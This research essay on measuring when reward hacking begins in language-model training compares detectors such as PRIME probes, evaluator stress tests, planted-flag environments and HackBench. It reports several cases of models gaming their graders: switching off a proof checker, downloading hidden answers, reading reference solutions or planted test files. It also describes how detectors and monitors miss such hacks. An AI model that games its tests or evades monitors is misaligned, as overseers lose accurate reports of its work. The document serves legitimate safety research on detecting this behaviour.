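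Which detector is better therefore depends on the developer's circumstances, so no benchmark can identify the best one for every developer. The averaging method can also change which detector ranks first, as with the pooled and per-dataset AUROCs that Quan and colleagues report. Researchers can still publish one main score for a benchmark if they report the penalties and the share of hacking runs they assumed, along with the delays, misses and false alarms that a reader would need to recalculate it.

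## Testing a claim of early warning

Lead time is the onset step minus the alarm step, so moving the onset 50 steps later adds 50 steps to every detector's lead. No other measure is as sensitive to the choice of onset. With a later onset, a detector's AUROC on rollouts stays the same and its distance from the onset may grow or shrink, but its lead always gets longer. In the logistic example, choosing a later onset turned an alarm that was 64 steps late into one that was 50 steps early.

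### Early compared with what?

Beigi and colleagues make the most detailed claim of early warning. They looked for signs that a coding model was learning how to exploit its reward, an ability they call PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation). It has three parts: judging whether a solution does the task (correctness self-assessment), predicting whether it will pass the incomplete tests (proxy recognition), and explaining how it could pass those tests and still fail the task (exploit reasoning).

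The main probe is a set of direct questions. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the researchers show the model the same programming tasks and solutions and ask one question about each part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then score its answers from 0 to 5. Because the tasks and solutions never change, a rise in the scores reflects a change in the model.

In the main experiment, the three parts cross a threshold of 0.25 near steps 27, 47 and 103. Beigi and colleagues also compute a combined score, the share of known hacks on which the model scores at least 4 for all three parts. This score passes 0.35 near step 124, and by their definition sustained hacking begins near step 164. The onset could also be defined as the peak in the gold pass rate, near step 100, or as the first hack, which came no later than step 40, since the paper's example of a hacked solution is from that step.

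| Signal | Step | Lead over the step-40 hack | Lead over the gold peak | Lead over sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | 13 | 73 | 137 |
| Proxy recognition | 47 | −7 | 53 | 117 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | −63 | −3 | 61 |
| Combined score | 124 | −84 | −24 | 40 |

If onset is defined as the gold peak, exploit reasoning gives no warning, and the combined score is 24 steps late. Only correctness self-assessment comes before all three events, but it is the least specific to hacking, because a model could also get better at judging code by training on good tests.

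The reference event can also be a decline in quality. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, check whether a language-model judge gives an answer a high score for its format or its content. Their Evaluator Stress Test changes the format alone, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and separately changes the content alone. It flags the answer if the score depends mostly on the format. A companion detector monitors the judge's scores for a falling correlation with human ratings.

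The researchers report that the detector gives warning a median of three checkpoints before visible decline, in training runs of ten checkpoints each. They define the start of decline as the first checkpoint where the human win rate is below 50%. Human raters supplied the preferences, but the researchers chose the threshold. Suppose the win rate peaks at 70% at checkpoint 3 and then falls five points per checkpoint. It is first below 50% at checkpoint 8, so an alarm at checkpoint 4 is four checkpoints early. If decline instead starts with the first five-point loss, the same alarm gives no advance warning.

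The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, but these figures come from a separate study of agents in games and other simulated environments, where experts labelled 2,156 episodes. They don't measure the three-checkpoint lead. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports the same number of episodes, precision and recall, but puts detection 12.3 episodes after hacking began. The 2026 paper lists an early warning of 2.1 checkpoints for these agents. Both results can be correct, because hacking may begin well before quality has fallen far enough to count as a decline.

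### Fixing the alarm threshold beforehand

Researchers can also lengthen the lead by lowering the alarm threshold. The combined PRIME score is about 0.15 in an honest model, so a threshold just above that would have given a much longer lead than 40 steps, probably with many false alarms. Beigi and colleagues say that the score still rises before the hack rate at thresholds near 0.35. This supports the claimed order of events, but the 40-step lead applies to only one threshold.

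Measurements, like thresholds, can depend on later data. Beigi and colleagues also measured the three parts from the model's internal activations, and these measurements cross their thresholds slightly earlier, near steps 22, 43 and 96. But the team used the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to each part. Nobody could have raised that alarm at step 22 of the same run. Directions taken from an earlier run might work, and that would be worth testing.

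Akter and colleagues have a similar timing problem. Their protocol for live use reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, but the two alarms they describe in detail came at checkpoints 3 and 4. If those runs had the median lead of three checkpoints, waiting until checkpoint 6 would have reduced the lead to zero in the first and one checkpoint in the second.

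Those two alarms also came from the correlation detector, which compares the judge with human ratings, so someone had to keep collecting ratings during training. The format test doesn't need ratings, but it caught only 12–18% of exploits that don't depend on format, such as flattery and invented citations, while the correlation detector caught 67–71%. A developer without fresh ratings would therefore lose much of the warning.

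Wang and colleagues chose their 12 pairs of onset thresholds in advance, and a claim of early warning also requires choosing the rule for raising the alarm beforehand.

### Beating the current hack rate

An elaborate signal adds little if counting hacks would have given the same warning. Beigi and colleagues tested this on 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained hacking. They grouped the checkpoints by current hack rate and combined PRIME score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

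| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Models that hardly hacked but had a high PRIME score later hacked more than models with a low score that were already hacking in 15–30% of rollouts. This is the paper's best evidence that PRIME gives useful warning.

However, the comparison ignores whether the hack rate is rising or falling. A model at 4% that was at 1% ten steps ago is in a different position from one that has stayed at 4%. The combined score rises during training, so checkpoints with high scores probably come later, when hacking is already accelerating. A baseline that used the current hack rate, its recent change and the step number would be harder to beat. Beigi and colleagues also don't say how many runs the 200 checkpoints came from. Neighbouring checkpoints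 in a run have nearly the same future, so the table contains much less independent evidence than 200 independent cases would.

The hack rate before training is a weak predictor of onset. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach hacks in half its rollouts. The initial rate may also be too low to measure without a huge number of samples.

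EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate such low rates by importance sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions that contained no reasoning, and used it to generate openings likely to lead to a hack. They then had the original model continue its reasoning from these openings. To correct for the effect of the openings, they weighted each resulting hack by the probability that the original model would write the opening itself, divided by the probability that the fine-tuned copy would write it. If those probabilities are one in a million and one in a hundred, the hack counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack.

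They tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, while fine-tuning it on examples of hacks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier post, the group had found it harder than expected to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning. These are the estimated and measured hack rates at some of the checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
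| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. If it were correct, 50,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain no hacks, but at the measured rate they would be expected to contain about 15. The measured rate at that checkpoint is uncertain because it comes from only two hacks in roughly 10,000 attempts, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. Some later estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the method is.

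The early estimates were too low because the openings were about deliberate cheating, while the model usually seemed to be hacking by accident at that stage. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 hacks came from reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only 17% of hacks did. Beigi and colleagues saw a related change when they showed their model known hacks. In its reasoning, the model defended 82% of them as correct at step 40, but only 14% at step 200. A detector that looks for deliberate cheating may therefore miss the first hacks, even if it gives good warning of the later, more systematic ones.

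The trend in EleutherAI's estimates looked more promising than their level. The researchers used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict whether each type of exploit would ever exceed a 10% hack rate. Over 16 cases, the AUROC was 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. But all six positive cases came from the model trained on hacks, as did two of the ten negatives. The other eight negatives came from models trained on unrelated data. A baseline that checks only whether a model was trained on hacks would therefore also score 0.90, and the perfect score improves on it only by ranking the two negatives from the hack-trained model below the positives. EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was too easy. It also chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

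Sampling a model's rare behavior is still difficult in general. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat simply sampling until the behavior appears and fine-tuning the model on those examples.

### Signals that rise without hacking

Many things change in a hacking run before the onset. To learn whether a signal predicts hacking, researchers also need runs in which the signal could have risen and no hacking followed.

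The controls for PRIME start too late to provide this. At about step 180, when the hack rate was already 40% and the combined score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training under different rewards:

| Reward after step 180 | Combined score at the end | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy tests | 0.78 | Rises towards 65% |
| Hardened tests, with all three known exploits blocked | 0.73 | Known exploits no longer pay |
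| Gold tests | 0.71 | Falls to 3% |
| Random numbers | About 0.15 | 4–7% |

The random-reward branch shows that a high score doesn't persist simply because training continues. In the gold branch, however, the score stays at about twice the 0.35 threshold while hacking nearly disappears, so a monitor using that threshold would keep raising an alarm while training was fixing the problem.

Beigi and colleagues interpret the persistent score as a capability the model has kept but stopped using. When they switched back to the flawed tests after 80 steps of gold reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This fits their interpretation, but the model also restarted from a 3% hack rate, which could explain some of the speed. If they are right, the score is a useful measure of how vulnerable a model is to a flawed reward, but a developer can't use it to predict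 whether the model will hack under the current one.

The missing experiment is to train the original model on hardened or gold tests from step 1. If the combined score still passed 0.35, that would suggest the score reflects learning to code and reason about tests. If it stayed near 0.15, the claim of early warning would be much stronger. The closest existing result comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that finished with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. Low scores and little hacking can therefore occur together, but such a small model may have been unable to answer the questions.

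Akter and colleagues tested their detector on legitimate improvements and reported a false-positive rate of 3.2%. This is reassuring about the method, but the rate is for individual outputs and doesn't give the chance of a false alarm over a whole training run.

Runs without hacking also have to last long enough, because a run that stops at step 200 might have begun hacking at step 220. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* notes that the timing of hacking varies between runs, and its researchers keep training until any hacking is fully established.

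### Repeating the run

In a single run, an alarm set in advance for a fixed step can give as much warning as any detector. An alarm set for step 124, for example, would have had the same 40-step lead as the combined PRIME score without examining the model. Repeated runs with different random seeds can distinguish a detector from a fixed alarm, because a real warning should come earlier in runs where hacking starts earlier.

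SimHack shows how much the onset can move. For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and adjusts the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch. Deng and colleagues fitted the adjustment rules to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used them to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter one.

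The simulator's average error was 11.3%, less than half the 23.5% error from using five real runs of the same recipe as the predictor. That baseline compares the median of five runs with the median of five others. Both medians are noisy, so the 23.5% mainly measures how much repeated runs differ.

Excluding the recipe whose runs mostly seem never to have crossed the threshold, the baseline's error is 26.9%. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 45% of the median for single runs. With a median onset of step 100, the onset would come before step 55 or after step 145 in about a third of runs. A detector should have to beat an alarm set for step 75 in every run, which would go off before the onset in about 70% of runs, with a median lead of 25 steps.

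Without that recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%, about half the baseline's. A fixed prediction can hardly do better, because the median it has to match is itself noisy. The result is so close to this limit that it needs repeating on new recipes. The simulator's advantage also nearly disappears for the more cautious 20th-percentile estimate, where its loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for the five real runs. It was still useful for choosing problem orderings. Hacking began 96.6% later, on average, with four orderings selected with its help than with four ordinary ones.

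Deng and colleagues use the last training step as the onset for runs that never cross the threshold. In a test of early warning, this convention would count a false alarm as a very early detection. If a detector sounds at step 100 of a 400-step run with no hacking, it would get a lead of 300 steps, and training for another 400 steps would raise that to 700. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this problem by recording only that the event had not happened by the last observation.

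Averaging runs before measuring the lead can also mislead. The 40-step lead for PRIME comes from averaged curves. Suppose half the runs jump to a 60% hack rate at step 100 and the other half at step 220. The average curve passes 25% at step 100, although the average onset is step 160. Researchers should measure the lead in each run and report its spread. If onsets vary by 45 steps and leads by only 10, the alarm is following the onset. When leads vary as much as onsets do, the alarm is going off at about the same step regardless of when the onset occurs.

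Repeating runs takes a lot of compute but is feasible for small models. SimHack's runs took about 13 GPU-hours each for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49 for the larger one, so twenty hacking runs and sixty clean ones would take about 1,100 or 3,900 GPU-hours. A test of PRIME would probably need at least the larger amount, since the signal barely appeared at 1.5 billion parameters.

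## Building a defensible ground truth for onset

Choosing an onset always requires some judgement, but researchers can order their choices so that detector results don't influence them. CHERRL follows part of the procedure below, since Wang and colleagues set their thresholds in advance, published an interval and had people label answers blind.

| Step | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the event | Two teams can apply the same rule | Other kinds of hack don't count |
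| Choose evidence the detector can't see | The label and the detector can't be the same rule | Extra instruments in the environment |
| Fix the thresholds before running detectors | Nobody can pick the onset that suits a detector | A poor threshold stays in the results |
| Have outsiders label shuffled samples | People check the automatic labels without hindsight | Reading time |
| Publish an interval | Readers see how uncertain the onset is | Similar detectors may tie |
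| Add clean runs, repeated seeds and new kinds of hack | The test covers false alarms and unfamiliar hacks | Most of the compute |
| Re-score under rival definitions | Readers see whether the ranking holds | A less tidy headline |

### Naming the event

A usable definition of onset might be "the first step at which at least 5% of rollouts pass the visible tests by reading or changing a protected file, provided the share stays above 2.5% for the next twenty steps." This definition specifies which behavior counts, whether the attempt has to succeed and how long the behavior has to last. A model that cheats only in other ways has no onset under it, so the benchmark can date only this kind of hack.

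Real transcripts show why the definition of onset needs precise wording. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collected 456 human-reviewed trajectories from more than 31,000 public agent runs. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof. The agent switched off part of that check and got full marks for an invalid proof. It also tried to edit some stored build files but abandoned the attempt, which had no effect on the score. Which command was the first hack can depend on whether the abandoned edit is counted as one.

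Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) define two categories in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. A pass is unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. It is also a violation if there is evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of an actual or intended effect on the grade. An onset benchmark could publish an onset date for each category.

### Evidence that the detector cannot see

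The pulse recording in the UCR archive is a good model for independent evidence. Detectors receive only the pulse signal, and the label comes from a parallel electrocardiogram that is abnormal at only one point. Wu and Keogh didn't use the electrocardiogram as the test signal because the anomaly would have been too easy to detect. They also note that the two signals are slightly out of step, since one is electrical and the other mechanical, so the scoring needs to allow for a small difference in timing.

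For reward hacking, the detector would read the transcript, and the label would come from another record where the hack is more obvious. For code, hidden tests can provide that record. In *hacktrace*, hidden tests and a language-model judge provide the labels but are never inputs to the monitor. If the judge reads the same transcript as the monitor, it is less independent than the hidden tests, because the judge and the monitor may miss the same things.

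Hidden tests also can't detect a model that copies the right answer. In another task from BenchShield, agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program to do this, while another downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Both got the same reward, and only a record of where the answer came from could distinguish them.

Zheng and colleagues record events in the software that runs the evaluation, such as which files reach the grader. Their system distinguished runs that used an exploit from runs that could have but didn't with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. This gap probably overstates how much the extra records help. Because 69% of the reviewed trajectories contain a hack, labeling every trajectory a hack would beat 36% if the only choices were hack or no hack. The file-access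 record is still the right evidence for this kind of exploit, because a transcript can leave out what happened on the host machine.

### Planted flags

An access log helps only if someone chose to monitor the right file. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting the exploits. They wrap an ordinary environment in software that handles every action the model takes. For each planted exploit, a function returns 1 if an action triggers it and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to interpret the transcript.

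They applied this to 21 text games. The thirteen single-player games each have a hidden file containing the solution, and five of them also have a bug in the rules. In the eight two-player games, a model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

Some of these flags are better evidence of hacking than others. The bug in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do by mistake. Reading a hidden solution is more suspicious, although Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

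*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script adds an admin/ folder containing the task's real solution and tests, and file watchers log every read or write as it happens. Five models attempted the tasks under five prompts, which produced 2,225 transcripts for about $2,500.

GPT-5.6 Sol triggered a flag in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning. A general warning about unintended solutions reduced that rate to 15.9%, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47.7% to 59.8%.

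Roth and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete". Every flag records a real access to the planted files, but the method misses any other kind of cheating, so the flags give a lower bound on the hack rate. The method is sound only in detecting access and doesn't establish motive. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The folder's README was meant to signal that the files were off limits, but the printed text only explains what they are for.

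Both papers test finished models. To date an onset, researchers would have to put the folder in a training environment and record the share of rollouts that access it at each step. Labeling would then take very little effort, but an obvious one-line baseline that searches each transcript for "admin/" would probably find most of the flagged hacks. Changing the folder's name and location between runs would make that search less effective. The text games already have versions that hide the solution better, including one that encrypts it and stores the key elsewhere.

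Planted files may also change when models cheat. In the command-line tasks, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the session, whereas exploits in BenchShield typically appeared partway through, after legitimate work. The tasks and agents differ, so this is only weak evidence that planted exploits are easier for models to find.

### Fixed thresholds and outside labellers

Researchers can use pilot runs to choose thresholds, then set those runs aside and publish a dated copy of the onset rule before running any detector on the scored runs. If a threshold works poorly, they can add a better one and report both.

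Researchers then need people to check the labels. In Luo and colleagues' paper, two authors independently labelled 39 passes as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 (87%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25 because most passes fell into one category, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. In every disagreement, the same person was the harsher judge.

A consistent difference of this kind moves the onset. In the logistic run, the hack rate reaches 5% at step 127, but a labeller who flags 1.5 times as many rollouts would see it reach 5% at step 116. Adding more samples wouldn't bring the two onsets together, so researchers should publish each labeller's onset as well as the combined one.

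The labellers should come from outside the project and, like CHERRL's annotators, should not see the training step or the reward. They should see the sampled rollouts in random order, including ordinary ones from early in the run, or they will learn to expect a hack.

Reviewers can't read every transcript, and the unread ones may contain more labeling errors than a benchmark can tolerate. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) has 10,919 transcripts, of which contractors and staff reviewed 2,690. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but estimates that 6% of them are mislabeled. That would be about 490 transcripts, while the whole dataset has 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking. METR sensibly tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

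### An interval from imperfect records

Flags and hidden tests make opposite mistakes, which helps in setting an interval for the onset. Suppose the planted flags in the logistic run never mark a non-hack but catch only 80% of hacks. The flagged share then reaches 5% at step 133, six steps after the true hack rate does. If the flags caught only half the hacks, it would reach 5% at step 146. Apart from sampling noise, the flagged onset can't come before the true one, so it marks the end of the interval.

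Hidden tests can mark the start if every successful hack produces wrong code. All the hacks then pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but so do some honest rollouts with mistakes. If 2% of honest rollouts do this, the share of all rollouts with this result reaches 5% at step 114, and the interval runs from step 114 to step 133.

The disputed rollouts are the ones that fail the hidden tests without triggering a flag. With 250 rollouts per step, there would be about 140 of them between those two steps. Outside labellers could read them all in a few days and perhaps narrow the interval considerably. Estimating a 5% hack rate to within one percentage point would require reading about 1,800 randomly chosen rollouts.

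This method doesn't work for copied answers because they pass the hidden tests. For those, the start of the interval has to come from labellers or a broader access log.

### Clean runs and repeated seeds

If a detector raises a false alarm in a share p of clean runs, the chance that it stays silent in all of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

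p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound with no false alarm | Upper bound with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

A detector that raised no alarms on CHERRL's two runs with an unexploited bias could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would raise no alarms across sixty clean runs only about 55% of the time, so researchers who want to show that such a detector's rate is below 5% should plan for more than sixty clean runs.

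The formula also assumes that the clean runs resemble the runs the detector will monitor. Sixty seeds of one arithmetic task would provide little evidence about false alarms in medical chat.

Closing a loophole doesn't guarantee a clean run. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 model-generated tasks, some designed so that hacking would succeed and others so that it would fail. Human reviewers found that 88% of the tasks designed to be hackable reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of those designed to make hacking fail did. Runs labelled clean therefore need to be checked with the same hidden tests, logs and outside labellers as other runs.

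A single run can also give the wrong impression of a training setup. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model for 720 steps with a penalty for responses that their monitor flagged. In one version, hacking stayed low with two random seeds and rose sharply with the third. If a setup leads to hacking in a third of runs, two runs will both look clean 44% of the time. Researchers should label each run separately as clean or not, instead of labelling the whole setup.

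### Inserted hacks and natural hacks

A benchmark should also contain kinds of hack that the detector's developers haven't seen. These are hard to produce by training. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but the Qwen models it trained learned to hack very slowly unless they were told to look for exploits.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) got more variety by editing transcripts. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In 128 of them, a language model inserted a hack chosen from a list of types and then changed later outputs to match. The other 41 contain hacks that the agents committed themselves. The detector has to name the exact commands that make up the hack, often a single command among hundreds.

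Inserted hacks have very precise labels because the researchers know which commands they added. But the agent's own commands stay the same, so it never builds on the hack or tries to cover it up, as an agent that had really cheated might.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.9, followed by Muse Wonder at 61.5. The other six models scored below 53. Li and colleagues average these scores over all 169 transcripts without separating inserted from natural hacks, so readers can't tell which kind is harder to find. Claude's 64.9 could come from a score of 70 on inserted hacks and 50 on natural ones, or from 60 on inserted hacks and 80 on natural ones.

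Publishing the two scores would be easy and useful, although 41 natural cases are enough to detect only a large difference. If F1 scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across transcripts, the gap between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on natural hacks may be too high, because Li and colleagues used that model to search for the candidate hacks that people then audited. Any hack it missed never entered the benchmark. Researchers can reduce this problem by searching with several models and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that none of them flagged.

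HackBench also has no clean transcripts. If researchers add some, they should insert harmless commands into them by the same method, or a detector could learn to recognise the editing. METR took a similar precaution with MALT. When it used a language model to remove mentions of instructions to misbehave from the agents' reasoning, it also ran the unprompted transcripts through the same process.

### Flaws that appear only in use

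A benchmark can seem sound until a model finds a loophole its designers missed. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, they found violations by Claude Opus 4.7 on 24% of 49 matched tasks and by the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%. In many of the violations they found, the model had read the reference solution in the code's version history.

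Newer models don't always cheat more. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and was zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues warn that the models ran with different settings, including access to version history and the network, so the rates don't measure capability alone.

In case studies by Luo and colleagues, blocking the recorded exploit could leave the same answer available by another route. Replaying the old exploit would then wrongly suggest that the patch had worked. Luo and colleagues therefore ran agents on the repaired tasks again and audited the new passes by the original standard. None of the attempts on the final versions reached the protected answers.

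For an onset benchmark, this means the labels can go out of date. If a stronger model discovers an unplanned exploit at step 80 and the planted one at step 200, flags on the planted exploit will put the onset 120 steps too late. Researchers should rerun the audit for each new family of models, publish a version number with the labels and re-score old detectors after any correction.

### Re-scoring

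If researchers save the hack rate and detector output at every step, they can re-score detectors under a list of onset definitions chosen in advance with almost no extra compute. They can then report how many pairs of detectors keep the same order under every definition. CHERRL's six detectors form 15 pairs, of which 11 keep their order and four change across three versions of the scoring: the published onset, the last step of each interval, and the published onset with the format run excluded.

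When two detectors swap ranks under different definitions of onset, one may be better at finding the first exploits and the other at recognising when hacking has become the dominant behaviour, so the swap doesn't necessarily mean they are tied.

### Objections

#### Natural runs have no certain onset

No hidden file records when a natural hack began, and researchers may not know which exploit to look for. The procedure can still give a rough interval, such as "absent before step 200 and common by step 400". That interval is too wide to tell good detectors apart, but it can expose a detector that always fires at step 50.

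Researchers therefore have to get precise scores from staged runs and use natural runs to check the ranking. If a detector leads on staged runs but does badly on natural ones, the natural result should count for more. But there may be too few natural cases to settle the matter. METR says the natural examples in MALT are few and lack diversity, and that strong results on the dataset are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real-world risks.

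#### Laboratories seldom release training logs

The large public collections mostly contain attempts by fully trained agents, which can't show how hacking spread during training. A laboratory could publish the number of flagged rollouts at each training step without releasing any text. Those counts would help researchers study typical hack-rate curves, but couldn't be used to test a detector that reads transcripts.

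It would be better for laboratories to run outside detectors on their private logs and publish the result for every run. Readers would have to trust the laboratories' labels, so an outside auditor should check a sample of them. Until that happens, small open models are the practical choice, though nobody knows how well their onsets represent those of frontier models.

#### Published hacks become targets

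Once a benchmark is public, developers can tune detectors to its exploits, and models may learn to avoid its traps. A model trained on text about planted admin/ folders might leave them alone and cheat elsewhere. Roth and colleagues have released all their command-line environments and transcripts, which helps others check their work but increases this risk.

METR released the MALT transcripts for 169 of its 403 tasks and withheld the rest, partly to avoid this kind of contamination. The designers of an onset benchmark could do the same and publish each hidden set when they retire it. Outsiders couldn't check the hidden labels until then, so the public part should be large enough to show how the designers label runs.

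#### A gradual change may have no onset

This objection is right about some runs. If the hack rate climbs from 1% to 50% over 115 steps, nothing special happens at 5%. An interval describes uncertainty about when the rate crossed a threshold, but reporting one doesn't make the crossing a distinct event in training.

A benchmark can instead use the whole hack-rate curve as its reference. Ustaomeroglu and Qu plot the hack rate at every training step for each seed, without averaging over time, so a reader can see which run went wrong and how quickly. A detector would estimate the hack rate at each step, and its error would be the total distance between the two curves:

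E = Σ |ĥ(t) − h(t)|

Here h(t) is the reference hack rate and ĥ(t) is the detector's estimate. If the rate rises from zero to 100% and the detector traces the same curve ten steps late, E is about 10, however steep the curve is. E still measures the delay in steps, but researchers don't have to choose an onset. The formula also works on clean runs. A detector that reports a 5% hack rate throughout a clean run of 400 steps gets an error of 20, the same as for a twenty-step delay, though whether those two mistakes are equally bad is a matter of judgement.

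Many detectors raise an alarm without estimating the hack rate. For these, researchers can report the hack rate at the time of the alarm. In the logistic run, the hack rate is 12% when an alarm sounds at step 150, and about 800 rollouts have been hacked by then if each step has 250 rollouts. Both figures stay the same whether researchers consider the alarm early or late.

The curve still depends on what counts as a hack, and it is noisy when there are few rollouts per step. A developer also has to choose a hack rate at which to stop training. But that threshold can reflect what would be lost by stopping that run, so two developers can choose different thresholds even if they agree about the data. Researchers should therefore publish the curve as the main reference and derive any onset steps from it.
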